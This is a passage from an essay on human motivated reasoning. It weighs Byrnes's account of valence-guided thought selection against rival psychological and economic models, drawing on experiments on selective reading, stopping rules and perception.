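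The impatience comes from the way people discount delayed rewards. Ainslie argues that their value falls along a hyperbola:

value now = size of reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose the daydreamer can imagine the job offer straight away, for a pleasure of 4, or spend ten minutes building up to it, for a pleasure of 10. If k is 0.2 per minute, the slow version is worth 10 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 3.3, so she skips to the offer. Half an hour earlier she would have preferred the slow version, which was then worth 10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1, against 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.6 for the quick one. With the constant discount used in the bus example, her preference would not reverse.

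People can't hurry outside events, so their appetite for the pleasure has time to recover. Football supporters have to wait for the result of a match, and it may disappoint them. The same goes for a novel read in order or a game of patience played without cheating. On this view, people value reality partly because it paces their pleasures. This may also give them a motive to tie their fantasies to facts, which brings the fantasies closer to belief.

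In *Thought for Food* (2010), Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau found evidence that repeatedly imagining a pleasure can reduce the desire for it. In one experiment, people imagined eating either 3 or 30 sweets, one at a time, then helped themselves from a real bowl. Those who had imagined eating 30 ate fewer. Repeatedly thinking about sweets was not enough to cause this, since imagining moving them into a bowl did not reduce how much people ate. Nor did imagining eating one food reduce how much people ate of another. People ate less because they wanted the food less, though they still liked its taste as much as before.

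This result fits both Ainslie's account and Byrnes's distinction between wanting and enjoying. However, the experiments measured how much people wanted real food, not how much they wanted to go on imagining it. The result also fits the prediction-error account, in which each imagined sweet leads to nothing and so lowers the value of the next. A delay could distinguish the two explanations, because a worn-out appetite should return after a rest, whereas a value that the critic has unlearned should stay low until something raises it. If people tired of a daydream but a week later found it as appealing as it was at first, with no relevant events in between, that would favour Ainslie's account.

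He also gives a reason to expect the results of the acquaintance experiment. The participants could not choose the scene or skip ahead, so the experiment set the pace of their imagined pleasures, and he thinks fantasies usually lack that outside pacing. If people wrote their own scenes, he would expect the effect on liking to shrink as they went on. The mice are harder for him to explain, because they could get the laser reward whenever they pressed the lever and still did not tire of it. He could reply that the laser bypasses appetite, while imagination has to work through it.

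### People who daydream for hours

For some people, daydreams don't seem to lose their appeal. In 2002 the clinical psychologist Eli Somer described six patients who spent so much time in elaborate fantasies that it interfered with their lives, and called the condition maladaptive daydreaming. Jayne Bigelsen and colleagues (2016) surveyed 340 people who said they had it and 107 who did not. The first group reported daydreaming for more than half of their waking hours on average. Many people with the condition describe plots and characters that they have kept going for years.

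They also generally say that they know the fantasies aren't real. Someone may spend an afternoon imagining that she is a famous singer without expecting anyone to recognise her in the street. If these reports are accurate, a thought can be very appealing and take up much of a person's time without becoming a belief.

An empty fantasy should have faded long before then, so something must be maintaining these. Relief is a strong candidate, because many people with the condition are lonely or distressed, and for them a daydream only has to be better than the alternative. Vivid imagery could supply some innate reward. The music may help as Ainslie describes, by giving the fantasy a rhythm the daydreamer can't rush, and a plot with setbacks would do the same. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with surveys, but they could by asking people to daydream without music, or by comparing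 days when people feel well with days when they don't.

In *Trapped in a Daydream* (2018), Soffer-Dudek and Somer asked 77 self-identified maladaptive daydreamers to fill in a report every day for two weeks. On days when their daydreaming was more intense or took up more time, they also reported more negative emotion. They may have been daydreaming to escape bad moods, or they may have felt bad because they had lost the day. Either way, the daydreams did not simply make them happy, which is a problem for explanations of the habit based on pleasure alone. It is less of a problem for Byrnes's account, because valence tracks wanting rather than enjoyment.

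Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Most participants diagnosed themselves, often after finding an online community for people with the condition, so the samples probably leave out heavy daydreamers who are content with their habit. People are also poor at estimating how they spend their time, and being absorbed in a daydream may make their estimates worse. Prompts sent to their phones at random moments would give better figures than asking them to remember a typical week.

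Daydreamers' reports that they don't believe their fantasies need particular care, because clinicians distinguish maladaptive daydreaming from psychosis partly by whether the person can tell fantasy from reality. Anyone who came to believe in her imagined singing career would probably receive a different diagnosis and be missing from the samples. Knowing that a fantasy is unreal also doesn't rule out a smaller effect on belief. A woman may be certain that she isn't famous and still overestimate her chances of passing an audition. Researchers could test for this effect by asking heavy daydreamers to bet on events related to their fantasies and comparing the odds they accept with those accepted by similarly talented people who daydream less.

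## How preferred thoughts become false beliefs

An amateur singer who overestimates her chances at an audition has a false belief. She keeps imagining applause because the thought is appealing, but she could imagine it all day and still know that judges reject most of the people they hear. Byrnes therefore has to explain how a signal that only keeps or drops thoughts can change what the singer believes.

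### Why a wish does not change what people see

On Byrnes's account, valence cannot directly write a belief into the world-model, because the world-model learns from errors in predicting sensory input, not from reward. Alexander makes the same point in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, using a lion where Byrnes used Ned's spider. If reward trained a tourist's visual system, the fright of seeing one lion would teach it not to recognise lions, and she would not know to flee the next one.

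Several readers, whose replies Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, objected that reward learning would itself favour seeing the lion. Reward learning aims to maximise total reward, so it favours a fright now if that prevents something much worse. Suppose a yellowish blob has a 10% chance of being a lion, a fright has a reward of −10, and a mauling, which is certain if the lion goes unnoticed, has a reward of −1,000. The average reward is then 0.1 × −10 = −1 for looking and 0.1 × −1,000 = −100 for not looking. A visual system trained on total reward would therefore learn to spot lions very well.

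Alexander answered with an example in which he buys Bitcoin and checks the price every day, with no plan to sell before he retires. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. He is never punished for misreading the arrow, particularly if he dies before retiring. If total reward trained his vision, falling prices should gradually start to look like rising ones, but they don't.

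The example shows that the eventual consequences of a mistake cannot be what keeps Alexander from misreading each arrow, but it doesn't prove that reward has no influence on vision. He allows that reward might shape vision only in broad ways, so that turning red arrows green would ruin his sight for everything else. Byrnes explains it more simply. The screen is red, and a world-model that predicted green would have to be corrected.

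The investor can still decide whether to look at the price. In the imaginary stock market, people on placebo were more eager to see their portfolios when the market had risen, though the difference was tiny. Alexander's tax example also involves a choice about whether to look. A woman is fairly sure she is behind on her taxes and dreads opening her budgeting program, so she leaves it closed and her finances get worse. He suggests that if the brain handled taxes entirely in reward-trained parts, she could convince herself that she had paid, and no letter from the tax office would change her mind. A 5% influence from reward could still teach her not to check. Byrnes's explanation doesn't require that 5%, because opening a program is an ordinary action and reward trains actions anyway.

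In a reply to Alexander, Byrnes suggested that people look at lions but not at tax files because different signals control the two actions. He thinks a visual area that helps choose what to look at gets a burst of dopamine when something scary or exciting happens, so that area is rewarded for noticing a lion. Turning towards the lion also involves the brainstem, which is outside the main reward system. Opening an email, however, is a deliberate decision that depends on the signal tracking whether life is going well. He said he was not sure of all the details. If he is right, wishful thinking should be weakest where danger attracts attention automatically and strongest where finding out takes a deliberate step.

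Alexander described a case somewhere in between. While on a diet, he was visiting friends who sometimes left brownies on their kitchen counter. He didn't want to see any brownies, but he didn't want to miss them either, so he glanced at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where they were most likely to be.

### From choosing evidence to believing

Leaving a tax file closed keeps a person ignorant, but to form a false belief she needs something that looks like evidence. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes imagines wanting to believe, strongly and sincerely, that socialists tend to be violent. He can't do this by willpower, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world-model learns from these stories as it would from any others, and he ends up with the belief he wanted.

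All 50 stories may be true, but his search returned only violent socialists. To find out whether socialists tend to be violent, he would have to compare how often they and other people commit violence. A search for violent socialists would return some even if nearly all socialists were peaceful. If he remembered this, the stories would hardly persuade him, but the thought would undermine his project, so he is likely to put it aside.

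Few people deceive themselves this deliberately, but Byrnes thinks ordinary learning can produce the same result. Over the years, people learn that taking a good argument against their view seriously may lead them to doubt it. If they find the prospect of doubt unappealing, reading the argument becomes unappealing too. An article can repel a reader because it might lead to doubt, just as the dull walk to the toy shop attracted the child because it led to a ball. She can avoid the article after reading only the headline, without knowing whether the argument is any good.

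Byrnes also describes how people can form false beliefs without choosing evidence. The world-model uses its copy of the valence signal to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is therefore likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. If two people guess how likely it is that Amazon is breaking antitrust law, the one who likes the company will probably guess lower. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Byrnes points out that it isn't always a mistake, since a firm that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres too.

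This qualifies the claim that the world-model is protected. Reward doesn't train the world-model to predict pleasant things, but the world-model can use a person's liking for something as evidence about that thing. The singer loves singing, and may take that as evidence that she sings well. The evidence is weak, because she has other reasons to love singing.

### How far selective reading can move a belief

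*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined decades of experiments on whether people choose evidence that supports their existing views. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their position and half of which contradict it. On average, people preferred the supporting titles by 0.36 standard deviations.

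*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias, reports the same result as an odds ratio of 1.92. If that means people choose 1.92 supporting articles for every opposing one, about 66% of the articles they choose (1.92 ÷ 2.92) are supporting. Dolores Albarracín similarly told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side close to one time in three.

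Suppose a woman reads 20 articles about something she would like to be true. The articles are independent, and each is strong enough to double or halve the odds. If she chooses from an evenly divided pool with the average bias, about 13 will favour her belief and 7 will oppose it. Starting from even odds, she reaches:

2¹³ ÷ 2⁷ = 2⁶ = 64 to 1

She is now more than 98% sure, at odds of 64 to 1. If she had picked articles at random, she would on average have read ten of each and stayed at even odds. The split between 13 and 7 came from her own preferences, so it should not have changed her mind. It did only because she ignored how she chose the articles. Reading more would increase her error, since 40 articles chosen in the same way would take her to about 4,000 to 1.

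These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Few articles justify doubling the odds, and if each one changed them by a factor of 1.2, she would end up at only 3 to 1. Articles can also cover the same events. If the 13 supporting articles covered eight separate events, while the seven opposing ones were all independent, the result would be 2 to 1, even if each event still changed the odds by a factor of 2.

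The odds ratio could instead compare the odds that a person picks any given supporting article with the odds that she picks any given opposing one. If she picks half the list, about 58% of her picks are then supporting articles, and after 20 articles she reaches odds of roughly 9 to 1. That would still be a large change of mind for someone who had learned nothing about the question.

Selective reading can also reverse a conclusion. Say 60% of the available articles oppose her belief. A random 20 would include about 12 against and 8 in favour, which makes the odds 16 to 1 against. With the bias of 1.92, about 11 of the 20 she reads will be in favour and 9 against, and she will believe it at odds of 4 to 1. This reversal stops once more than about 66% of the available articles oppose her belief, because most of the ones she reads will then oppose it too. An empty wallet is the extreme case,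 because every look inside shows that there is no money.

### Choosing, stopping and arguing back

Hart and colleagues report an average preference for supporting material, but its strength varied a lot. It was stronger when the available information looked good and weaker when the information looked poor. In a 1969 experiment by Aaron Lowin that they include, people preferred supporting material when the arguments were strong, but opposing material when the arguments were weak. This makes sense if people are avoiding doubt, since a weak opposing argument raises little of it. Hart and colleagues also found a weaker preference among people who were confident in their views, who may expect those views to survive a counterargument.

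The preference reversed when opposing information helped people achieve a goal. In a 1964 experiment by Lance Canon, confident people who expected to take part in a debate mostly chose material from the other side, which could help them win. This also fits Byrnes's account, but an account that can explain both the preference and its reversal needs to specify people's goals in advance.

All these experiments measured whether information agreed with people's existing views, which people may have held for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* comes closer to testing the effect of wishes. People tended to choose reassuring information when researchers suggested that their health was at risk, possibly even when the information conflicted with their own opinion. The researchers call these conclusions tentative.

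A wish can also improve someone's reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. A card showing an even number would refute the rule if it had a vowel on the back, but only about a quarter of people turn it over. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) gave some people a rule implying that those who shared their personality traits tend to die young. These people were much better at finding the cards that could refute the rule than people whose rule didn't threaten them.

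The designer avoided looking for flaws in her widget because doing so meant keeping an unappealing outcome in mind. For Dawson's volunteers, the thought that the rule might turn out to be false was appealing, because they hoped it was. Most of them could presumably have tested a rule properly all along, but needed a reason to do it.

People can also bias their evidence by choosing when to stop gathering it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva with a paper strip that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought this meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it meant they were healthy. Similarly, Gesiarz and colleagues (2019) found that people stopped gathering evidence earlier when it supported the conclusion they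 wanted than when it supported the one they hoped was false, according to ScienceDaily's *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (2019).

Stopping early can produce false beliefs even in someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly. Imagine a person with 100 questions to settle. For half of them, the pleasant answer is true. Each piece of evidence again doubles or halves the odds. She accepts the pleasant answer once the odds reach 4 to 1 in its favour, but accepts the unpleasant one only when they reach 16 to 1. A pleasant answer she accepts is therefore true four times in five, and when she accepts the unpleasant answer, the pleasant one was true only one time in 17. If x is the share of questions on which she accepts the pleasant answer, then:

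(4/5)x + (1/17)(1 − x) = 1/2, so x ≈ 0.60

She accepts about 60 pleasant answers, of which about 12 are false, and about 40 unpleasant answers, of which about 2 are false, so most of her mistakes are pleasant answers. She wouldn't be overconfident if she remembered that she was only 80% sure of the pleasant answers. The harm comes from treating both kinds of question as equally settled.

People who encounter an unwelcome argument may look for faults in it. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), who asked people to set their feelings aside when judging political arguments. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. The thoughts they wrote down were mostly criticisms of those arguments. They seldom criticised arguments for their own side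 or tried to strengthen opposing ones.

This seems at first to be awkward for Byrnes, because if people drop unappealing thoughts, they should spend less time on arguments they dislike. He would have to answer that they were mainly thinking about how to defeat the argument, which is an appealing goal. The written thoughts support that answer, though people wrote them down afterwards and may have left out moments of doubt. A person who reads both sides can therefore still end up with a biased sample, made up largely of her own objections.

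The essay argues that these biases compound, because each stage of thinking works with what the previous one let through. Suppose the woman with 20 articles also discounts each opposing one by a tenth, so that seven of them count as 6.3. Her odds rise from 64 to 1 to about 104 to 1 (2⁶·⁷ to 1). Memory could add to this, but probably not by much. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that people remember welcome information only slightly better, and that results vary widely. People sometimes have a reason to remember an unwelcome fact, since they may need to argue against it.

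Hutmacher and colleagues also discuss the suggestion that wishes affect only how a person selects and evaluates evidence, and not how she then revises her belief in light of the evidence as she has judged it. This is close to Byrnes's claim about the world-model. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the debate as unsettled, and the earlier experiment in which L-DOPA made people learn less from bad news is one reason to leave it open.

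### Whether people see what they want to see

Evidence that wishes change perception itself would count more strongly against Byrnes's claim. A 2019 brain-scanning experiment seemed to provide it. Thirty people looked at images that blended a face with a scene and judged which was stronger. Before each image, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on one of the two. Participants won 40 cents when a teammate's bet was right or an opponent's was wrong, and lost 40 cents otherwise. The bets paid out according to the actual image, whatever the participant said, and each correct judgment earned another 10 cents, so participants did best by ignoring the bets.

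Participants still leaned towards the answer they hoped for. When they wanted to see a scene, activity in visual areas of the brain also looked more like the response to a scene, and this shift was larger in those whose judgments were more biased. This suggests that the bias affected what they saw, not only what they said. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews evidence of this kind and argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through different brain systems.

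Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, dispute this. In one of their experiments, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. Some earned 10 cents for correctly answering "first" and 1 cent for correctly answering "second", and the rest had the amounts reversed. These eye movements normally follow perceived speed, so a change in perception should have affected them too. The payments biased answers by 1.75 on the researchers' measure, but eye movements by only 0.04.

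The result favours a bias in answering, but the experiment was small, and its data are also consistent with a perceptual bias up to about half as large as the bias in the answers.

Other experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that where people look affects what they see. Sixty people searched for faint digits in two places, knowing that one place usually held the more valuable digits. On average, their gaze landed slightly closer to that place, and those who looked closer to it detected its digits better. After accounting for gaze, the researchers found no difference in how well people saw the two places. In another experiment, 24 people viewed blends of faces and houses while looking at a fixed point. The face and house seemed equally strong at 43% face when people looked between the face's eyes, and at 49% face when they looked at a prominent part of the house.

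Byrnes needs this kind of effect. A person who hopes for a face may look at the eyes, receive more evidence of a face, and honestly report one. But nobody in the face-and-house experiments stood to gain from seeing either, so the experiments show that gaze can bias perception but not that it caused the bias in the scanner. Repeating the bets while people look at a fixed point would help test whether it did. If the shift in visual activity disappeared, the claim that the world-model is protected would look fairly secure.

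If the shift remained, Byrnes could still attribute it to attention, because people can attend to the face in a blend without moving their eyes. The 2019 results offer some support for this, since brain areas that control attention were more active when people gave the answer they wanted. But this explanation makes his claim harder to test. To refute it, researchers would need to show that a wish changes what people see even when their gaze and attention stay the same, and they have no perfect way to keep attention constant.

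### Feedback and habits of checking

Byrnes explains in *Valence & Beliefs* that wishful thinking is rare in much of ordinary life because people learn to check when their mistakes quickly hurt them. They learn this through the same reinforcement learning that otherwise leads them to avoid bad news. For example, most people don't fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. They would like the answer to be yes, but if they are wrong, they get wet that day.

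Politics provides much less of this training. A voter with a false belief about an economic policy will almost never change the outcome of an election, and she can't easily tell whether the policy worked. Being wrong therefore does her very little harm, but if she investigates, she may immediately face hours of mildly unpleasant reading, followed by an argument with her friends.

The tax file example shows that the prospect of serious personal harm isn't enough to make someone look if the harm is far off. Suppose opening the file would cause the woman 10 units of dread today, leaving it closed would bring a penalty equivalent to 100 units, and she discounts the future by 10% a month. A penalty due next month counts as 90 units now, so she opens the file. A penalty due in two years counts as only 100 × 0.9²⁴, or about 8, so she leaves it closed. Meanwhile, each month without a letter may look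 like evidence that nothing is wrong, so her ignorance can turn into a false belief even if she never searches for evidence.

A commenter called Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposed that the attention a thought gets depends on the probability that it is right multiplied by how valuable it would be if it were. Bear and colleagues found a similar pattern in what comes to mind, which depends on how common something is multiplied by how good it is. With frequent feedback, people learn the probabilities and can discount an attractive thought that is unlikely to be right. Gabriel argued that without feedback, value mostly determines which thoughts get attention. He thought this was nearly always true of abstract questions.

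Some experimental evidence supports the importance of consequences. Hutmacher and colleagues report that paying people to be accurate can somewhat reduce motivated reasoning. In a 1982 experiment by Dieter Frey, one of those Hart and colleagues collected, people could still reverse a decision they had made. They preferred information that supported the decision after a small loss, but information that contradicted it after a large one. Byrnes suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help a little with political beliefs by making errors expensive.

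But habits of checking don't seem to carry over automatically from one subject to another. Clinical psychologists also seek out information that favours the diagnosis they already have in mind, according to research that Hutmacher and colleagues cite. These psychologists may seldom learn for certain that a diagnosis was wrong. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* likewise concludes that intelligence and expertise usually fail to reduce bias, because they help people defend their conclusions as well as correct them.

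Byrnes places some hope in the fact that almost everyone wants to have accurate beliefs. A person who takes pride in checking her beliefs has a reason to check them even when a mistake wouldn't harm her. But she may settle for feeling accurate. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a long-standing view that people want their conclusions to seem objective, so they look for respectable reasons to believe what they already prefer.

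The singer could read one harsh review, find a flaw in it, and come away thinking that she had faced the criticism. She would learn more by singing at auditions every month, or by sending recordings to strangers who don't know which singer is asking. Either way, she would not be choosing the evidence herself. She would still have to decide to do it, and if she expects bad news, her wish has the most influence on that decision.

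## Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

An amateur singer can overrate her chances at an audition without having avoided bad reviews. She may take her love of singing as a sign of talent, or enjoy believing she is talented enough to put up with occasional rejection. Her family may have praised her for years, so that she concluded she was talented without wishing it were true. Or believing in her talent may make it easier to convince an agent. Psychologists, economists and biologists have developed each of these possibilities into a theory. In most everyday cases, these theories and Byrnes's thought selection all predict the same overconfidence, so telling them apart requires cases where their predictions differ.

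### Feelings as evidence

Byrnes thinks valence influences beliefs in two ways, only one of which involves keeping and dropping thoughts. The other is the halo effect, in which the world-model uses a person's liking for a thing as evidence about it. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he argues that this happens even when people try to prevent it, as when two people try to judge a dancer only on his skill.

Byrnes considers valence-guided thought selection useful, with wishful thinking as an unfortunate side effect. Brains build world-models to make good decisions, and valence is their estimate of what is good.

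The standard evidence comes from Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), who asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to rate a technology as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless, especially when they had to answer quickly. Reading a few sentences about a technology's benefits also tended to lower their estimates of its risks. Byrnes accepts these findings but suspects that some participants misunderstood the question. Asked how beneficial preservatives are, a person in a hurry may instead answer whether they are good overall, without holding a false belief about their risks.

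The halo effect depends on whether someone likes a thing, whereas thought selection depends on what she wants to be true of it. Suppose a woman loves shopping at Amazon but has bet that its shares will fall, so she would be pleased to learn that the company had broken the law. If she has five seconds to estimate the chance that it did, the halo effect should keep her estimate low. If she has an hour to research the question online, thought selection should raise her estimate, because she will enjoy looking for evidence of guilt.

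David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024) argue that feelings can lead even a perfectly Bayesian reasoner to a wishful conclusion. In their model, setting a goal changes how a person feels about what she learns. The difference between the feeling she expected and the feeling she has is an affective prediction error, and she treats it as information.

Two lawyers start with the same file and think guilt and innocence equally likely. The defence lawyer feels better than she expected when she reads about an alibi. If, in her experience, such pleasant surprises have been twice as common when a claim was true, she should favour innocence by 2 to 1. The prosecutor is pleasantly surprised by a fingerprint and, by the same reasoning, favours guilt by 2 to 1. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they felt. But their feelings came partly from the sides they were on, and a lawyer who knew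 this would discount them. Whether the lawyers count as rational therefore depends on how well we expect people to understand the causes of their own feelings.

Melnikoff and Strohminger support the model with five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to reproduce the analyses. They reproduced the results of the first two experiments after rewriting some of the code, and the findings of the first three held up when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth experiment and could only partly reproduce the fifth. Their work makes calculation errors in the early experiments less likely, but they collected no new data.

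In a new experiment, researchers could tell the lawyers where their feelings come from. If the lawyers had been using those feelings as evidence, this should reduce their bias. Thought selection predicts a smaller reduction, because the lawyers would still want to win.

### Beliefs chosen for their benefits

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker propose that people hold pleasant beliefs because the pleasure outweighs the harm those beliefs do. They start from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to things. A singer who expects to succeed at an audition enjoys the weeks before it, but she may also turn down other work.

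Suppose her true chance is 50% and she overestimates it by b. Say that this adds 10b to her pleasure, while the bad decisions that follow cost her 50b²:

net benefit = 10b − 50b²

The harm grows with the square of the error because a slightly mistaken belief changes her decisions only slightly, and a decision close to the best one is nearly as good. Overestimating by one percentage point brings 0.1 of pleasure and does only 0.005 of harm. The net benefit is greatest at b = 0.1, so she should believe that her chance is 60%. If bad decisions did ten times as much harm, she should overestimate by only one point. In this model, a little optimism is always better than none, and people should be less optimistic when mistakes do more harm.

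If a belief affects no decisions at all, however, this trade-off does nothing to restrain it. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, add a mental cost that increases as a belief departs from the evidence. With a common measure of that departure, the result is simple:

odds she believes = odds the evidence supports × w

The factor w multiplies the odds a person gives an outcome. It is above 1 when they want the outcome, and it rises the more they want it. If w is 2, a chance of 50% becomes 67%, a chance of 1% becomes about 2%, and a chance of zero stays at zero. This explains why nobody believes their wallet is overflowing just because they wish it were. It also implies that wishes should affect belief most when the evidence is ambiguous.

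In both models the wish acts on the belief itself, so a person could attend to all the evidence and still end up too optimistic. Byrnes's main mechanism, by contrast, requires some choice about what to look at or think about. If a wish multiplies the odds once, strong enough accumulated evidence will outweigh it, but selective reading adds a new error with every article.

Gesiarz and colleagues addressed this in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, the experiment in which people stopped gathering evidence earlier when it favoured the conclusion they wanted. According to their model, people started out closer to that conclusion and gave more weight to evidence for it. The starting point resembles w. The extra weight can increase the bias as more evidence arrives, which is closer to what Byrnes describes, although it applied to evidence people had already seen.

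In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues tested the economic theories more directly. Participants identified patterns, some of which meant they might get an electric shock or lose money. Giving the wrong answer did not protect them, but they still identified the threatening patterns less accurately than the others. As Caplin and Leahy's formula implies, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to make out.

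Engelmann and colleagues also found that paying people more for accuracy reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. A simple trade-off between pleasure and cost doesn't easily explain this, because higher pay makes a mistake more expensive whether or not effort helps. The result fits Byrnes's account better, because payment gives people a reason to keep looking, which helps only if looking longer can show them more.

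Both accounts have trouble explaining another of their results. The bias disappeared when the patterns signalled possible gains, although people presumably enjoy looking forward to a gain. Byrnes has difficulty because he expects anxiety to hold attention on a threat, whereas these participants seemed to miss it. He could answer that one mild shock doesn't cause enough anxiety to capture attention. Dollard and Miller's older theory, in which relief from fear rewards a person for turning away, fits the result without this adjustment.

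### Beliefs as bets

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) also treats believing as a decision, but his model gives no advantage to the outcome a person hopes for. He proposes that people first unconsciously estimate how likely each hypothesis is. They then weigh what they would gain or lose by accepting it if it is true and if it is false, and consciously believe the hypothesis with the higher expected value.

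In his example, a person puts the probability of dramatic climate change at 20%. Accepting it is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

If believing that climate change is a hoax is worth only 2, she will believe in climate change, even though she unconsciously thinks it unlikely. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain if God exists. He measures her confidence by the difference between the values of the two beliefs, here 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Oddly, doubling every payoff would then double her confidence without any new evidence.

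Now suppose she would be happier if the climate were changing, perhaps because she dislikes cold winters, and that this is worth an extra 5 to her. She gets that 5 if the hypothesis is true, whatever she believes, so it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the value of accepting the hypothesis and the same to the value of rejecting it. The difference is still 1.6. Only the consequences of holding the belief count, such as whether her friends would ridicule her.

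Rigoli's best evidence is an experiment by Adam Harris and colleagues (2009). Participants read about a child who kept eating apples in an orchard where some were poisonous, and estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. Participants gave higher estimates if they read that the father would listen to their estimate and could then put up a fence than if they read that he could do nothing. Rigoli's model predicts this result because dismissing the danger has worse consequences when somebody could prevent it.

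The participants who could influence the father also had a reason to exaggerate, whatever they privately believed. Thought selection could also explain their estimates, because thinking about a fence brings up the appealing idea of a safe child, while thinking about a child's unavoidable death is only horrible. Asking participants to bet on the outcome, without telling the father, would help show whether they believed their own estimates.

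A football supporter with no bet on a match and no friends to please is a clearer test. Under Rigoli's model, she has no reason to be optimistic, whereas thought selection predicts that she will dwell on her team's strengths. Rigoli reports that reviews of research on probability judgments have found optimism in some experiments, pessimism in others and neither in the rest. If Byrnes is right, the optimism should come mostly from experiments that let people choose what to consider. Sorting the existing experiments this way would test his proposal without the need for new ones.

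### Explanations without a wish

People may also reach different conclusions because they started with different information. Suppose the singer's cousin Anna has no evidence either way about the singer's talent but wants her to succeed, and the wish triples the odds Anna gives, from even to 3 to 1. Another cousin, Ben, doesn't care whether the singer succeeds, but relatives he trusts have already persuaded him that the odds of talent are 3 to 1. A good recording that doubles the odds would bring both cousins to 6 to 1, and a bad review that halves them would bring both to 1.5 to 1. Anna and Ben will agree whatever the evidence, so nobody can tell from their responses which of them has the wish.

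Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proved a general version of this and developed it further in a formal treatment in 2025. In a natural model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, every motivated person has what he calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated reasoner who starts with different beliefs but would believe exactly the same things after any evidence. So showing that a Bayesian could have responded as Anna did is no evidence that she lacks a motive.

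This weakens some of the evidence for motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge's participants spent longer criticising political arguments they disagreed with, but a person who is already confident of a conclusion has good reason to suspect a mistake in an argument against it. Byrnes's proposal depends mainly on which evidence people look for, and Little's proof is less relevant to that.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem. He asked people for a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then gave them a message that the answer was higher or lower than their figure, and asked them to judge whether the source was reliable. Suppose a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one always reports the opposite. By people's own estimates, each source has a 50% chance of sending the message "higher". The message therefore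 gives them no reason to trust the source more or less, whatever they believed beforehand.

People nevertheless put more trust in sources whose messages suited their politics, on topics including crime, immigration, climate change and gun laws. Differing priors can't easily explain this, unless people misreported their midpoints. Thaler's design detects a motive but doesn't identify how it works. Participants might have spent longer thinking of reasons welcome messages could be true, or the wish might have changed their beliefs directly.

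Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a different explanation, in which people adjust their beliefs until they fit together. A juror who starts to lean towards a guilty verdict may find a blurred fingerprint clearer and an alibi less convincing, and both changes then make guilt seem more likely. Simon and Read apply the idea to confirmation bias, the halo effect, motivated reasoning and several other biases. A wish can be one of the things that have to fit, but the same process can bias a juror who doesn't wish for either verdict.

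Coherence and thought selection predict different reactions to good news when someone leans towards a conclusion she doesn't want. Suppose a shopkeeper calmly suspects that this year's sales will be slightly below last year's. Coherence should lead her to discount a good week because it doesn't fit her suspicion, whereas thought selection should lead her to dwell on it. She needs to be calm because otherwise Byrnes could attribute her pessimism to anxiety.

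### Assigning the motive at random

Researchers can rule out differences in prior knowledge by randomly assigning people a motive. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this with more than 600 Americans, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes. The researchers gave each person a fake personality test, then assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged statements that flattered one of the countries, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

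The researchers measured separately how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements in general. Someone who usually says "true" when a statement seems more than 50% likely might need only 40% when it flatters her team. She would then accept more of the flattering statements, both true and false. Participants shifted in this way, more readily accepting statements that favoured their own team and less readily accepting those that favoured the other team.

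People on the two teams knew the same things on average, so this is strong evidence that prior knowledge isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for thought selection. A member of Team Spain could have searched her memory for Spanish scientists, as Byrnes would expect, but her new liking for Spain could also have produced a halo effect, or she could have said "true" just out of loyalty. A short time limit would make it harder to search memory, and paying for correct answers would discourage people from answering out of loyalty.

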